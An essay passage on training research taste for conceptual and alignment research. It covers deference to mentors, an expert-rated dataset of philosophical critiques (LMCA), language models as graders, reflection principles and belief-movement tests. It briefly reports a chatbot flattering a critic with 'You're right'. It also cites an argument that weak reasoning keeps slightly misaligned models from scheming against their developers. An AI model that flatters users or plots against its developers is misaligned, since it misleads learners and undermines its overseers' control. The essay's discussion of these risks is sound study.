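The scoring also penalises anyone who sees something the panel missed. Custers (2018) explains in *The script concordance test* that a candidate who sides with a minority of the experts loses credit. If the dental work really had no bearing on the abscess, a student who knew this would get 0.3, while one who shared the majority's mistake would get 1. In medicine, examiners can sometimes catch such mistakes because researchers have measured and published how much certain findings change the odds of a disease.

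More experienced doctors score higher. On the test where medical students averaged 51.6%, doctors in specialist training averaged 71.2%. This is evidence that the test measures something people learn through medical training. It is weaker evidence that they learn to judge accurately, since they might also be picking up their teachers' habits, much as philosophy students learned the standard verdicts on famous cases.

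### Copying the expert's mistakes

The more closely a learner matches an expert, the more of the expert's mistakes they share. Two of the researchers whose suggestions Olah collected on his page object to relying on mentors. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, writes that he made most of his research errors when he listened to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work came from ideas that everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov goes further and says his only advice on research taste is not to listen to advisers, because established researchers have their own agendas. He admits that this could also be a reason to ignore his advice.

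Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warns about survivorship bias, since we mostly hear from people whose unpopular ideas worked. Suppose a mentor advises against 40 ideas, and 36 of them are bad. The mentor is right nine times out of ten, but a successful researcher may remember the four good ideas and forget the 36 bad ones. Olah also suspects that many PhD students would struggle if they had to plan their own research from the start.

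His reply is a good defence of listening to mentors early on, since a beginner who ignores their mentor has to rely on their own judgment, which is probably worse. But the reply doesn't help a learner recognise the four good ideas. Szegedy could find out that his mentors were wrong because someone could try the ideas and see whether they worked, but conceptual researchers usually can't test ideas this way.

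Learners may also adjust their ideas to suit the person who rates them. Olah has met PhD students who change their interests to fit what their adviser will accept, and he thinks this produces worse research and deprives them of the chance to develop taste. Regular ratings out of ten could strengthen this temptation.

### Rival mentors

One remedy is to learn from several mentors who disagree. Olah suggests looking for nearby schools of research with different taste, stating the strongest version of their view, and working out why one agrees or disagrees. MATS tells its trainees to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor thinks without automatically accepting their mentor's conclusions. It invites speakers with opposing views, mixes trainees from different research groups in housing and discussion groups, and has let several trainees change mentors. These are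 sensible precautions, but MATS doesn't report measuring whether trainees defer less as a result.

Extra mentors help only if they make different mistakes and are individually better than chance. If five mentors each pick the better of two ideas 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If they are all guessing, the majority is right half the time. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study may have been close to guessing on those difficult pairs, which would explain why combining five of them didn't help.

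Mentors from rival schools should share fewer mistakes than mentors from one school. But alignment researchers read many of the same papers and discuss them on the same forums, so even rivals may share a framing that none of them questions. And when mentors disagree, the learner has to decide who has the better argument, which is part of the skill the learner is trying to acquire.

Disagreement is still useful because the learner can see from it which verdicts not to memorise. If mentors from opposing schools all think an objection fails, the learner has some reason to believe them, but if they split, a practice exercise shouldn't award full marks for siding with the majority. Hintze showed trainees the minority view when his experts couldn't agree. Klein and Borders did the same when their three remaining experts disagreed, but they had dropped five other experts, whose views the trainees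 never saw.

### Reasons as well as scores

Another remedy is to ask for reasons, which a learner can dispute, as the entrant in ARC's contest did. Reasons may also be more reliable than overall verdicts. The doctors who examined biopsies, for example, identified informative features but combined them badly.

A learner can copy a panel's reasons as well as its answers, so asking for reasons doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) asked 209 medical students to explain their answers to test questions. About 99% of the answers that earned credit came with reasoning that matched the experts', and about 99% of those that earned none came with faulty reasoning, so the students evidently weren't scoring by luck. But Wan and colleagues judged the reasoning against the panel's, so if the panel had been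 wrong, a student who repeated its mistake would have counted as reasoning correctly.

A correct verdict can also come with a worthless explanation. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, keeping only those that had led to correct predictions. Its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when they trained it on the results alone. They suspect that many of the explanations were unsound because the model had been close to guessing when it wrote them. A human expert's explanations should be better, but experts often rely on knowledge they can't put into words, and a mentor pressed for a reason may invent one that sounds good.

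Reasons help most when the learner can test them without the mentor. For example, a learner can check a mentor's claim that a definition of "goal" fails because it would count a thermostat as having goals. But if the mentor says that a research direction "doesn't get at the core of the problem", the learner has to ask what the core is, and the answer may be just as vague.

This suggests adding a step to Olah's exercise in which the learner and mentor each rate an idea again after discussing it, and record who changed their rating and why. If the mentor sometimes changes a rating because the learner has found a counterexample, the discussions are correcting at least some of the mentor's mistakes. If only the learner ever changes, the mentor may be right, but the learner has reason to suspect that they are mainly learning to agree.

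## A dataset of rated arguments: how far experts agree on conceptual quality

Olah's exercise and the fire officers' training both depend on experts' judgments, which are little use to a learner if an equally good expert would have judged the opposite. Cooper and colleagues measured how much experts agree about conceptual arguments by rating hundreds of objections to short texts and comparing their scores. They also spent hours discussing some of the differences.

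Their paper, dated September 2025, describes 442 texts, which they call positions, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Most come from books, blogs and students' coursework. The paper also describes 951 objections to these positions, called critiques. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

### Arguments in context

The project is based on the view that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the rater can see which considerations the position already accounts for. Cooper and colleagues add that scoring one aspect at a time sometimes helps.

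One position in the dataset, for example, is that selecting a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique is based on person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find such views attractive at first, but philosophers know of serious objections to them. Raters had to decide whether to rate the critique on its initial appeal or count those objections against it, and they didn't always agree. A mentor who hears a half-formed research idea has even less context, so experts probably agree less about such ideas than about the texts in this dataset.

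The project also assumes that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. Its only support for this is that people normally reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. The doctors who examined biopsies noticed the right features but combined them badly. Similarly, a researcher might rate every argument in a debate correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Two critiques of one argument

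Philosophers often say that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. One position in the dataset presents a purported counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look purely factual, and the conclusion follows from them.

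A tempting but mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept it without contradiction. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim.

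Three raters (Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order below) scored both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Scale | What it measures | Critique of the first premise | Critique of the second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
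| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The two critiques reach the same conclusion and begin with the same words, but the raters gave one almost no marks and the other almost full marks. They could score the critiques this way without settling whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

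Multiplying centrality by strength gives the fraction of a reader's confidence that the critique should remove. Suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either is. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Completely refuting X would lower this to 50%, which removes a third of the confidence, so attacking X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6, so the chance of Z falls by a sixth, to 62.5%.

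Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. The rating screen hid who had written it, although raters could often recognise a language model's style. If a position was ambiguous, raters gave most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique did worst. This rule could also help people practising counterexamples, because it stops them from counting a counterexample as successful when it relies on misreading the position.

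### How far apart the raters were

Cooper and colleagues measure the disagreement between two raters as a weighted distance. The difference between their overall scores counts for 50%, the difference in the product of centrality and strength for 20%, the differences in correctness and clarity for 10% each, and the differences on the last two scales for 5% each. For very unclear critiques, only the overall and clarity scores count. On the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise, Nguyen and Cooper differed by 0.05 overall and by 0.1 in strength, so the distance between them was 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.045.

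Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred. The table compares her first ratings with her colleagues' ratings and with those of GPT-5, the best of the language models tested.

| Second rater | Critiques in common | Distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
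| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The experts were clearly closer to one another than to the model. It is harder to say whether a gap of 0.15 is small in absolute terms, because the average critique scored only a little over 0.3 overall, and two people can easily agree that an obviously bad critique deserves a score near zero.

The separate scales should show a learner whether they attacked an unimportant claim or attacked an important one badly. But the raters often couldn't separate centrality from strength. For a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, Cooper gave 0.5 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products of the two scores are almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.32. A learner with a low centrality score should therefore ask which claim the rater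 thought the critique was attacking before concluding that they chose the wrong target.

Small differences in the middle of the strength scale also mean little. When two raters' scores there differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes could not find a concrete reason. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had an explanation.

### Before and after discussion

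To test agreement more closely, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings and revised their scores. Under the instructions, they could change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, never just because others disagreed.

| Ratings | Distance from the raters' average after discussion |
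|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after she checked them, before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The raters' first ratings thus predicted the group's final scores fairly well, and better than the model's ratings did. They predicted the order of the critiques even better. Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of critiques of the same position, and when a rater put a pair in the wrong order, the penalty was the gap between the two final scores. If the final scores were 0.45 and 0.43, for example, the penalty was 0.02. The average penalty was between 0.007 and 0.024 for first ratings, compared with 0.173 for random scores on the whole dataset, so the raters rarely misordered critiques whose final scores were far apart. A mentor short of time might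 therefore do better to ask learners to rank several critiques than to score them.

The most practical finding for a mentor comes from Cooper's second look at her scores. She could compare them with the scores of the best language models, but felt that this helped much less than checking her own work. After checking, her scores were nearly as close to the final average as the raters' scores were after discussion, and checking took far less time than the meetings. Four people spent seven hours discussing 52 critiques, which is more than half an hour of expert time per critique.

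The test favors the raters because the final average includes each rater's own final score, and people who talk for eight hours may converge on the view of whoever argues best. But the raters also agreed closely about the strength of a critique whose conclusion some of them accepted and others rejected, which is hard to explain if raters simply reward their own side.

Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different ideas about how much detail a critique needs. Discussion brought the vast majority of them down to 0.3 or less, which is still a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the three that remained larger, the position is that only active interference by other people can make someone unfree, so poverty doesn't reduce freedom. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at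 birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters differed on how compelling they found the example.

In another example, the proposal was to relocate households so that every district matches the country's ethnic proportions, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, depending on how far they thought anyone making the proposal must already have taken that right into account.

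Alignment researchers often argue from imagined cases, as the critique about freedom does. When one mentor rejects a learner's counterexample because it "doesn't feel like a problem", another may react quite differently, and careful marking will not remove the difference.

### What averaging raters can and can't fix

A later release of the dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a model's result as the correlation between the model's overall scores and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The dataset's creators estimate that even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85, because the experts' scores contain errors.

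In standard measurement theory, a perfect judge's correlation with noisy ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. The ceiling of 0.85 therefore implies that the experts' scores have a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. More than half of the critiques have only one expert rating, so 0.7 is a reasonable guess for the reliability of a single careful expert with a rubric, though perhaps slightly high.

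Averaging ratings from more raters increases reliability by a predictable amount. Suppose each rating combines a judgment that all raters share with an error independent of the other raters' errors. The reliability of a single rating, *r*, is the share of its variance that comes from the shared judgment. Averaging *k* raters leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, usually written as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.7, averaging two raters gives a reliability of 1.4/1.7, or 0.82.

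One mentor's ratings of a single learner's work would probably be much less reliable. The dataset's critiques range from worthless to complete refutations, and those extremes are easy to tell apart. One learner's critiques will be more alike. If the standard deviation of their real quality is half as large, the shared variance falls to a quarter of 0.7, or 0.175. The error variance is still 0.3, so reliability drops to 0.175/0.475, or 0.37. The learner would then need four raters to get back to 0.7.

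Reliability can also be high partly because raters share a mistake. Suppose that, of the 0.7 that raters share, only 0.4 reflects the real quality of a critique, and 0.3 reflects a common taste, such as one for short formal objections. Averaging the ratings keeps both parts. The last column of the table shows how well the average would then track real quality.

| Raters | Reliability across the whole dataset | Reliability for one learner's critiques | Correlation with real quality across the dataset, given the shared taste |
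|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Eight raters would look almost perfectly reliable, but their average would track real quality only a little better than one rater does. Adding more raters could never raise the average's correlation with quality above 0.76. I invented the split between quality and taste, and nobody knows the real one. The four main raters worked together on the same project, so they may well share a taste, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. A stronger test would use raters from rival schools of philosophy and alignment research who had never discussed the rubric together.

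### Language models as judges

The raters built the dataset mainly to test language models and improve their conceptual reasoning. In 2025, newer and larger models usually ranked critiques better than older and smaller ones. GPT-5's average penalty for misordered pairs was 0.080, a little under half the penalty for random scores. The models did less well at absolute scoring, where only a few of the best had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average score. Similarly, a student could get 53% on the medical test by always answering 0.

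Letting a model reason at length before answering made no clear difference. The penalty for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while the penalty for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, Arnold's plan to train people on puzzles with known answers may have the same problem, although a language model's learning is weak evidence about a person's.

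Models have improved since. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into a score out of 100. LMCA counts for 60%. A consistency test counts for 20% and checks, for example, that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many about agents that interact with copies of themselves or with accurate predictors of their behaviour. The estimated ceiling for the index is 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

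On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. One model got 98% of the decision-theory questions right, which left little room for improvement on them. Models had more room to improve on the ratings, where the developers loosely expected them to start approaching the ceiling in about a year.

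We can't tell how well Opus 5 judges arguments from its overall score of 73.6. If it got full marks on the other two tests, its LMCA score would be (73.6 − 40)/0.6, or 56, so 56 is the minimum. A second human expert wouldn't score 85 either. If each expert's ratings have a reliability of about 0.7, two experts' ratings should correlate at about 0.7, so a model that scored 70 would agree with the experts about as well as another expert does. Cooper and colleagues report that experts still agree with one another more than models agree with them.

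These comparisons are biased both for and against models. The creators deliberately added critiques that the best models rated differently, which makes the test harder for models. But Cooper rechecked some of her ratings that differed most from those of strong models, which may have moved a few closer to the models' ratings. Models might also do better by picking up on style, since long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong and critiques by language models are disproportionately weak.

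Published work seems mostly to use the ratings to test whether models judge arguments well, though researchers could also use them to train models to do so. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), a paper about shaping how models behave, uses a smaller version of the dataset, with 287 positions and 763 critiques, to measure how far its models' scores are from a human's.

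williawa (2026) opposes such training in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, and argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AI systems safe, because it prevents slightly misaligned models from developing coherent plans against their developers. Supporters accept that better reasoning could make such scheming more likely, but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh that risk. A mentor can use an existing model for marking without taking a side.

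### Marking a learner's critique within minutes

The 2026 release includes a procedure that a mentor could adapt for learners. One model writes a new critique of a position that already has, say, three rated critiques. A second model receives the rubric, the three critiques and their ratings, and then rates the new critique. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as "fairly accurate".

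A learner could take the first model's place. They would write a critique, get scores and reasons within a minute or two, and try again while they still remembered their reasoning. A human expert who needs ten minutes per critique would spend more than three hours a week marking four critiques from each of five learners. The scoring model could mark as many as the learners wanted to write, which would meet the conditions for deliberate practice of a repeatable task and prompt feedback.

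The obvious worry is that a model's ratings may be inaccurate, as they were for the argument about Aunt Dahlia. Claude Opus 4 gave the critique of the first premise 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, and praised it for noticing a hidden "ought". Its rating was 0.73 away from Cooper's (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1), about five times the typical distance between two experts. A beginner is likely to make the same mistake, and Claude would have given them a high mark and a fluent explanation of why their answer was right.

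Cooper and colleagues found this failure fairly typical of the models they tested in 2025, which often reached a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Showing a model some rated examples first made it more thorough and prevented some of these mistakes. Newer models probably make fewer of them, but learners are least likely to catch the mistakes they would also make themselves.

A language model could check a learner's account of someone else's argument, as the instructors did in the Princeton seminar, but it would sometimes disagree with a human marker. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* tested whether models could recover the premises behind a moral conclusion. Another model marked the answers by checking whether each premise matched one on a reference list. The researchers had selected this marker by comparing its verdicts with a person's, and the two reached a Cohen's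 kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.52. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, they agreed 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5, or 76%, of the time. With disagreement on about one verdict in four, learners would need a way to appeal.

Flattery is a problem when learners appeal to a language model. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to a critic who told ChatGPT that it tends to agree with a counterargument instead of assessing whether it is better or worse than expected, and ChatGPT answered, "You're right". One exchange doesn't show how common this is. But if a model agrees whenever a learner objects, the learner loses the kind of correction that the entrant in ARC's contest got when an organiser withdrew one objection and then raised a better one.

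Training a model to please its users could also make it a worse judge from the start. Cooper and colleagues considered this possibility but found that more capable models still ranked critiques better. This is only mildly reassuring for learners, because the models were rating strangers' critiques, with no user in the conversation to please.

Some precautions are easy. The learner could submit each critique in a new conversation without saying who wrote it, and mix it with critiques that experts have already rated. If the model gives the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise a high mark, the learner knows not to trust its other marks on that position. The learner could also ask the model for the best reply to their critique and check that reply themselves, which depends less on the model's verdict. An expert would still need to re-mark a random sample every few weeks, without seeing the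 model's scores, to find out whether learners were improving or had only learned to write what the model marks highly. A trial like this would be fairly easy to run, since the rated positions already exist and researchers can request access to them.

### Critiques and framing

Even with a perfect marker, writing and rating critiques would train only some of the component skills. Learners practise producing counterexamples when they write critiques, and judging arguments when they rate other people's. In both cases somebody else has chosen the position, so learners don't practise deciding what is worth arguing about.

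The rubric even discourages reframing. In its example, the position is only that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than another voting system. A critique that the single transferable vote is more likely to elect extremists gets 0 for centrality, because the position wasn't that this system is better overall. This is the right way to mark a critique, since otherwise people could score points by changing the subject. But suppose someone argues that a certain definition of "goal" satisfies a list of mathematical requirements, and a learner replies that the requirements have nothing to do with whether an AI is dangerous. That reply could be the most valuable comment on the definition, but it would get 0 for centrality under the same rule.

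## Predicting one's own later revisions

Learners can practise without a panel or an answer key by predicting their own later judgments, much as Nanda's trainees predict their mentor's answers. A learner writes down a framing of their own, such as a definition or a statement of the problem, and forecasts how they will see it after a month or after colleagues have criticised it. When the time comes, they write down their new view and score the forecast against it.

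Predicting one's own later revisions takes almost no effort, and it is one of the few exercises in which the learner chooses the question. Writing the predictions down also helps, because hindsight bias may lead someone who abandons a definition in June to believe they had doubted it since May.

### Why a foreseeable change should happen now

Suppose a learner is 70% confident that a framing is good, but expects to be only 40% confident after a colleague criticises it. If they trust the criticism they expect, they already have a reason to lower their confidence and should do so without waiting for the colleague.

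Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain one evening and updates the figure the next morning. Someone reads the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast is then defective, because the forecaster's own procedures already imply a lower number. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold, which he calls the General Reflection Principle.

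Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a stricter version, roughly that a person's confidence in a claim should equal the average of the confidence levels they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a learner thinks there is an 80% chance that a month's work will raise their confidence to 90%, and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 40%. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so they should be 80% confident now. They can correctly forecast that their confidence will probably rise, but they can't coherently expect it to rise on average, because the likely small rise has to balance the unlikely large fall.

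A learner can still forecast how far their confidence will move, whether up or down, or which part of a definition they will revise first. The second kind of forecast trains them to notice confusion, because they have to look for the part they trust least. If they expect to drop a clause, they can examine it immediately, so the exercise is useful even before anyone scores the forecast.

The standard objection is that people sometimes expect their judgment to get worse. Ulysses knew that he would want to steer towards the sirens when he heard them, and he had his crew tie him to the mast instead of concluding in advance that he should. Someone who expects to feel fit to drive after six drinks shouldn't conclude that they will be. Briggs notes many apparent counterexamples to the principle, and van Fraassen says most of his critics' examples resembled the Ulysses story.

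His weather forecaster example is a good answer for people who endorse the process that will change their minds. The forecaster wrote the manual and wants to follow it, whereas Ulysses didn't want to follow the sirens. Learners need to decide which case theirs resembles before they defer to the view they expect to hold later.

The principle also applies most easily to a claim the learner can already state. Before the idea of natural selection occurred to Darwin, he could not have estimated the probability that he would come to believe it. At most he could have estimated the chance that he would end up with some explanation he had not yet thought of. Learners can likewise estimate the chance that they will replace a framing with one they haven't thought of, but they can't work out the better framing from that estimate.

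### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it occurs and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Learners get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a learner believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a learner who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

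Suppose a learner defines an AI as accepting correction if it never acts to stop people from switching it off. They then make four forecasts about how they will see this definition in a month, after two colleagues have read it.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will have extended the definition to cover retraining as well as switching off | 60% | No | 0.36 |
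| I will have extended it to cover what the AI fails to do as well as what it does | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| My confidence in the definition will have moved by at least 20 points | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| I will have stopped defining acceptance of correction by how the AI behaves | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.325, which is worse than answering 50% to everything, though four forecasts are far too few for that to mean much. The learner can still learn from the second one, where a colleague described an AI that notices its off switch is broken and tells nobody. This AI passes the definition because it has not acted to stop anyone, but it clearly shouldn't pass. The learner had looked for gaps in the kinds of correction covered and hadn't considered omissions, so they can check for those next time. The first forecast was also a warning, because if the learner thought they would probably extend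 the definition to retraining, and trusted the process that would lead them there, they should have considered extending it straight away.

A good score is easy to fake because the learner decides whether to revise. Someone who predicted with 95% confidence that they would keep a definition can get a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0025 by ignoring criticism. To make this harder, the learner could put the forecasts away, rewrite the framing from scratch a month later, and ask a colleague to compare the two versions.

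A forecast can also score badly because things went better than the forecaster expected. Arnold gave a 10% chance that he would still be suggesting several plans to a colleague, and he kept the habit, so his forecast got a Brier score of 0.81.

### Comparing movement with certainty

Another check uses the whole history of a learner's confidence and doesn't require a forecast. A Bayesian revises their beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. A Bayesian who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) express this as an equation in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

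Movement here is the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's probability for the claim. It is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the person is sure either way. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. If a belief changes from *p* to *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). The first minus the second is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). By the reflection principle, the expected value of *q* is *p*, so the expected difference is zero. The same is true of every later step, so expected total movement equals the expected total fall in uncertainty.

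Suppose a learner's confidence in a framing goes from 0.5 to 0.8, down to 0.6 and then up to 0.9. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22. Uncertainty, calculated as p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16. The movement exceeds this reduction by 0.06.

This doesn't show that they did anything wrong, because the two quantities have to match only on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and perfectly updates their probability that both will be heads.

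| Tosses | Belief that both are heads | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

A perfect reasoner's beliefs therefore move too much half the time and too little the other half. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main statistical test only when total movement across all questions is at least 3. At 0.22 per question, reaching 3 would take 14 questions.

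Even then the test often misses real errors. In simulations of people who give every piece of evidence 20% too much weight, the test detected the error only 23% of the time with 30 questions, each involving up to 100 pieces of evidence. With 100 questions, it detected the error 62% of the time. A conceptual researcher who tracks ten framings for a year will have much less data than that.

### What the check can find

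This method suits conceptual work because nobody needs to know the true answer. A learner can record their confidence in "power-seeking is a useful concept for predicting what AI systems will do" and dozens of other claims for a year, then compare the totals. Too much movement suggests that they overreact to each new argument or forget the old ones, while too little suggests that they underreact or read new arguments as support for what they already think.

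Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made nearly 600,000 forecasts about 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. That figure includes a final move to certainty once the outcome was known, which would be impossible for a conceptual question. But the test can also be run without the outcomes, and leaving them out raised the excess to 32%.

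The excess also seemed to be a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess in the second. This is encouraging for a trainer, because a stable fault is worth diagnosing. But the researchers only analysed existing forecasts, so their study doesn't show whether people who learn about the fault can correct it.

A learner might both overreact and underreact to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If the same is true of arguments, a researcher might lose too much confidence in a definition over minor doubts and too little after a decisive counterexample. The two errors could partly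 cancel in the totals, so the learner should also look at the individual changes.

Random variation in how people report their confidence also adds movement, though usually not much. In one of the simulations, when a belief of 50% was reported as anything from about 40% to 60%, the apparent excess movement was about 8%.

### How to pass without thinking well

The easiest way to pass the test is never to change one's mind. Someone who stays at 0.8 whatever they hear has zero movement and zero fall in uncertainty, so the two are equal, as the test requires. The test also fails to detect someone who ignores a particular kind of argument, because their beliefs look exactly like those of a Bayesian who never came across it.

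The test also misses errors in revisions that start from 50%. When *p* is 0.5, the factor 2*p* − 1 is zero, so the difference is zero wherever the belief goes next. A learner who starts every question at 50% and always jumps to 75% on hearing the first argument could have foreseen each jump, but the jumps themselves add nothing to the difference.

More seriously, a learner's beliefs can be consistent with one another and have nothing to do with the subject. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who updates correctly on signals from the wrong process will pass the test. Larrick and Feiler's astrologer could therefore pass by following the stars carefully, as long as nobody added the real outcomes to the record. Passing is only weak evidence that a learner's reasoning is sound, although failing over many questions is evidence that something is wrong with it.

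### A researcher forecasts her own verdicts

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (Lagerros, Gooen and Van Nostrand, 2019) reports the closest experiment to the exercise, though it involved history rather than conceptual research. The experiment tested whether other people could predict the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than the rest of Europe's did.

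She spent three minutes on each claim, forecasting how credible she would find it after ten more hours of research. Nineteen people, recruited mainly through forecasting and effective altruism circles, then predicted what she would conclude after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. She then researched eight randomly chosen claims, spending six hours in total.

The researchers used a logarithmic score, in which 0 is perfect and worse forecasts score more negative. The average of the 19 people's forecasts scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that happens. Van Nostrand's own early forecasts scored about −4, which is like giving it a 5% chance. A group of paid online workers did about as badly as she did.

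The 19 forecasters had weeks to work on the claims, while she had three minutes for each, so the comparison doesn't show that people are worse at predicting themselves than others are at predicting them. Before reaching her verdicts, she also read the evidence the forecasters had collected, with their opinions removed, which may have brought her closer to their forecasts. The researchers call the project an exploration rather than a controlled experiment.

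One of their explanations is that most of the improvement may have come from widening the range of possible verdicts, and that averaging two or three forecasts was enough to do this. If so, Van Nostrand's main mistake was to underestimate how far her view might move. A learner could easily make the same mistake about a framing. They would find out by recording the range in which they expect their later confidence to fall, and counting how often it falls outside.

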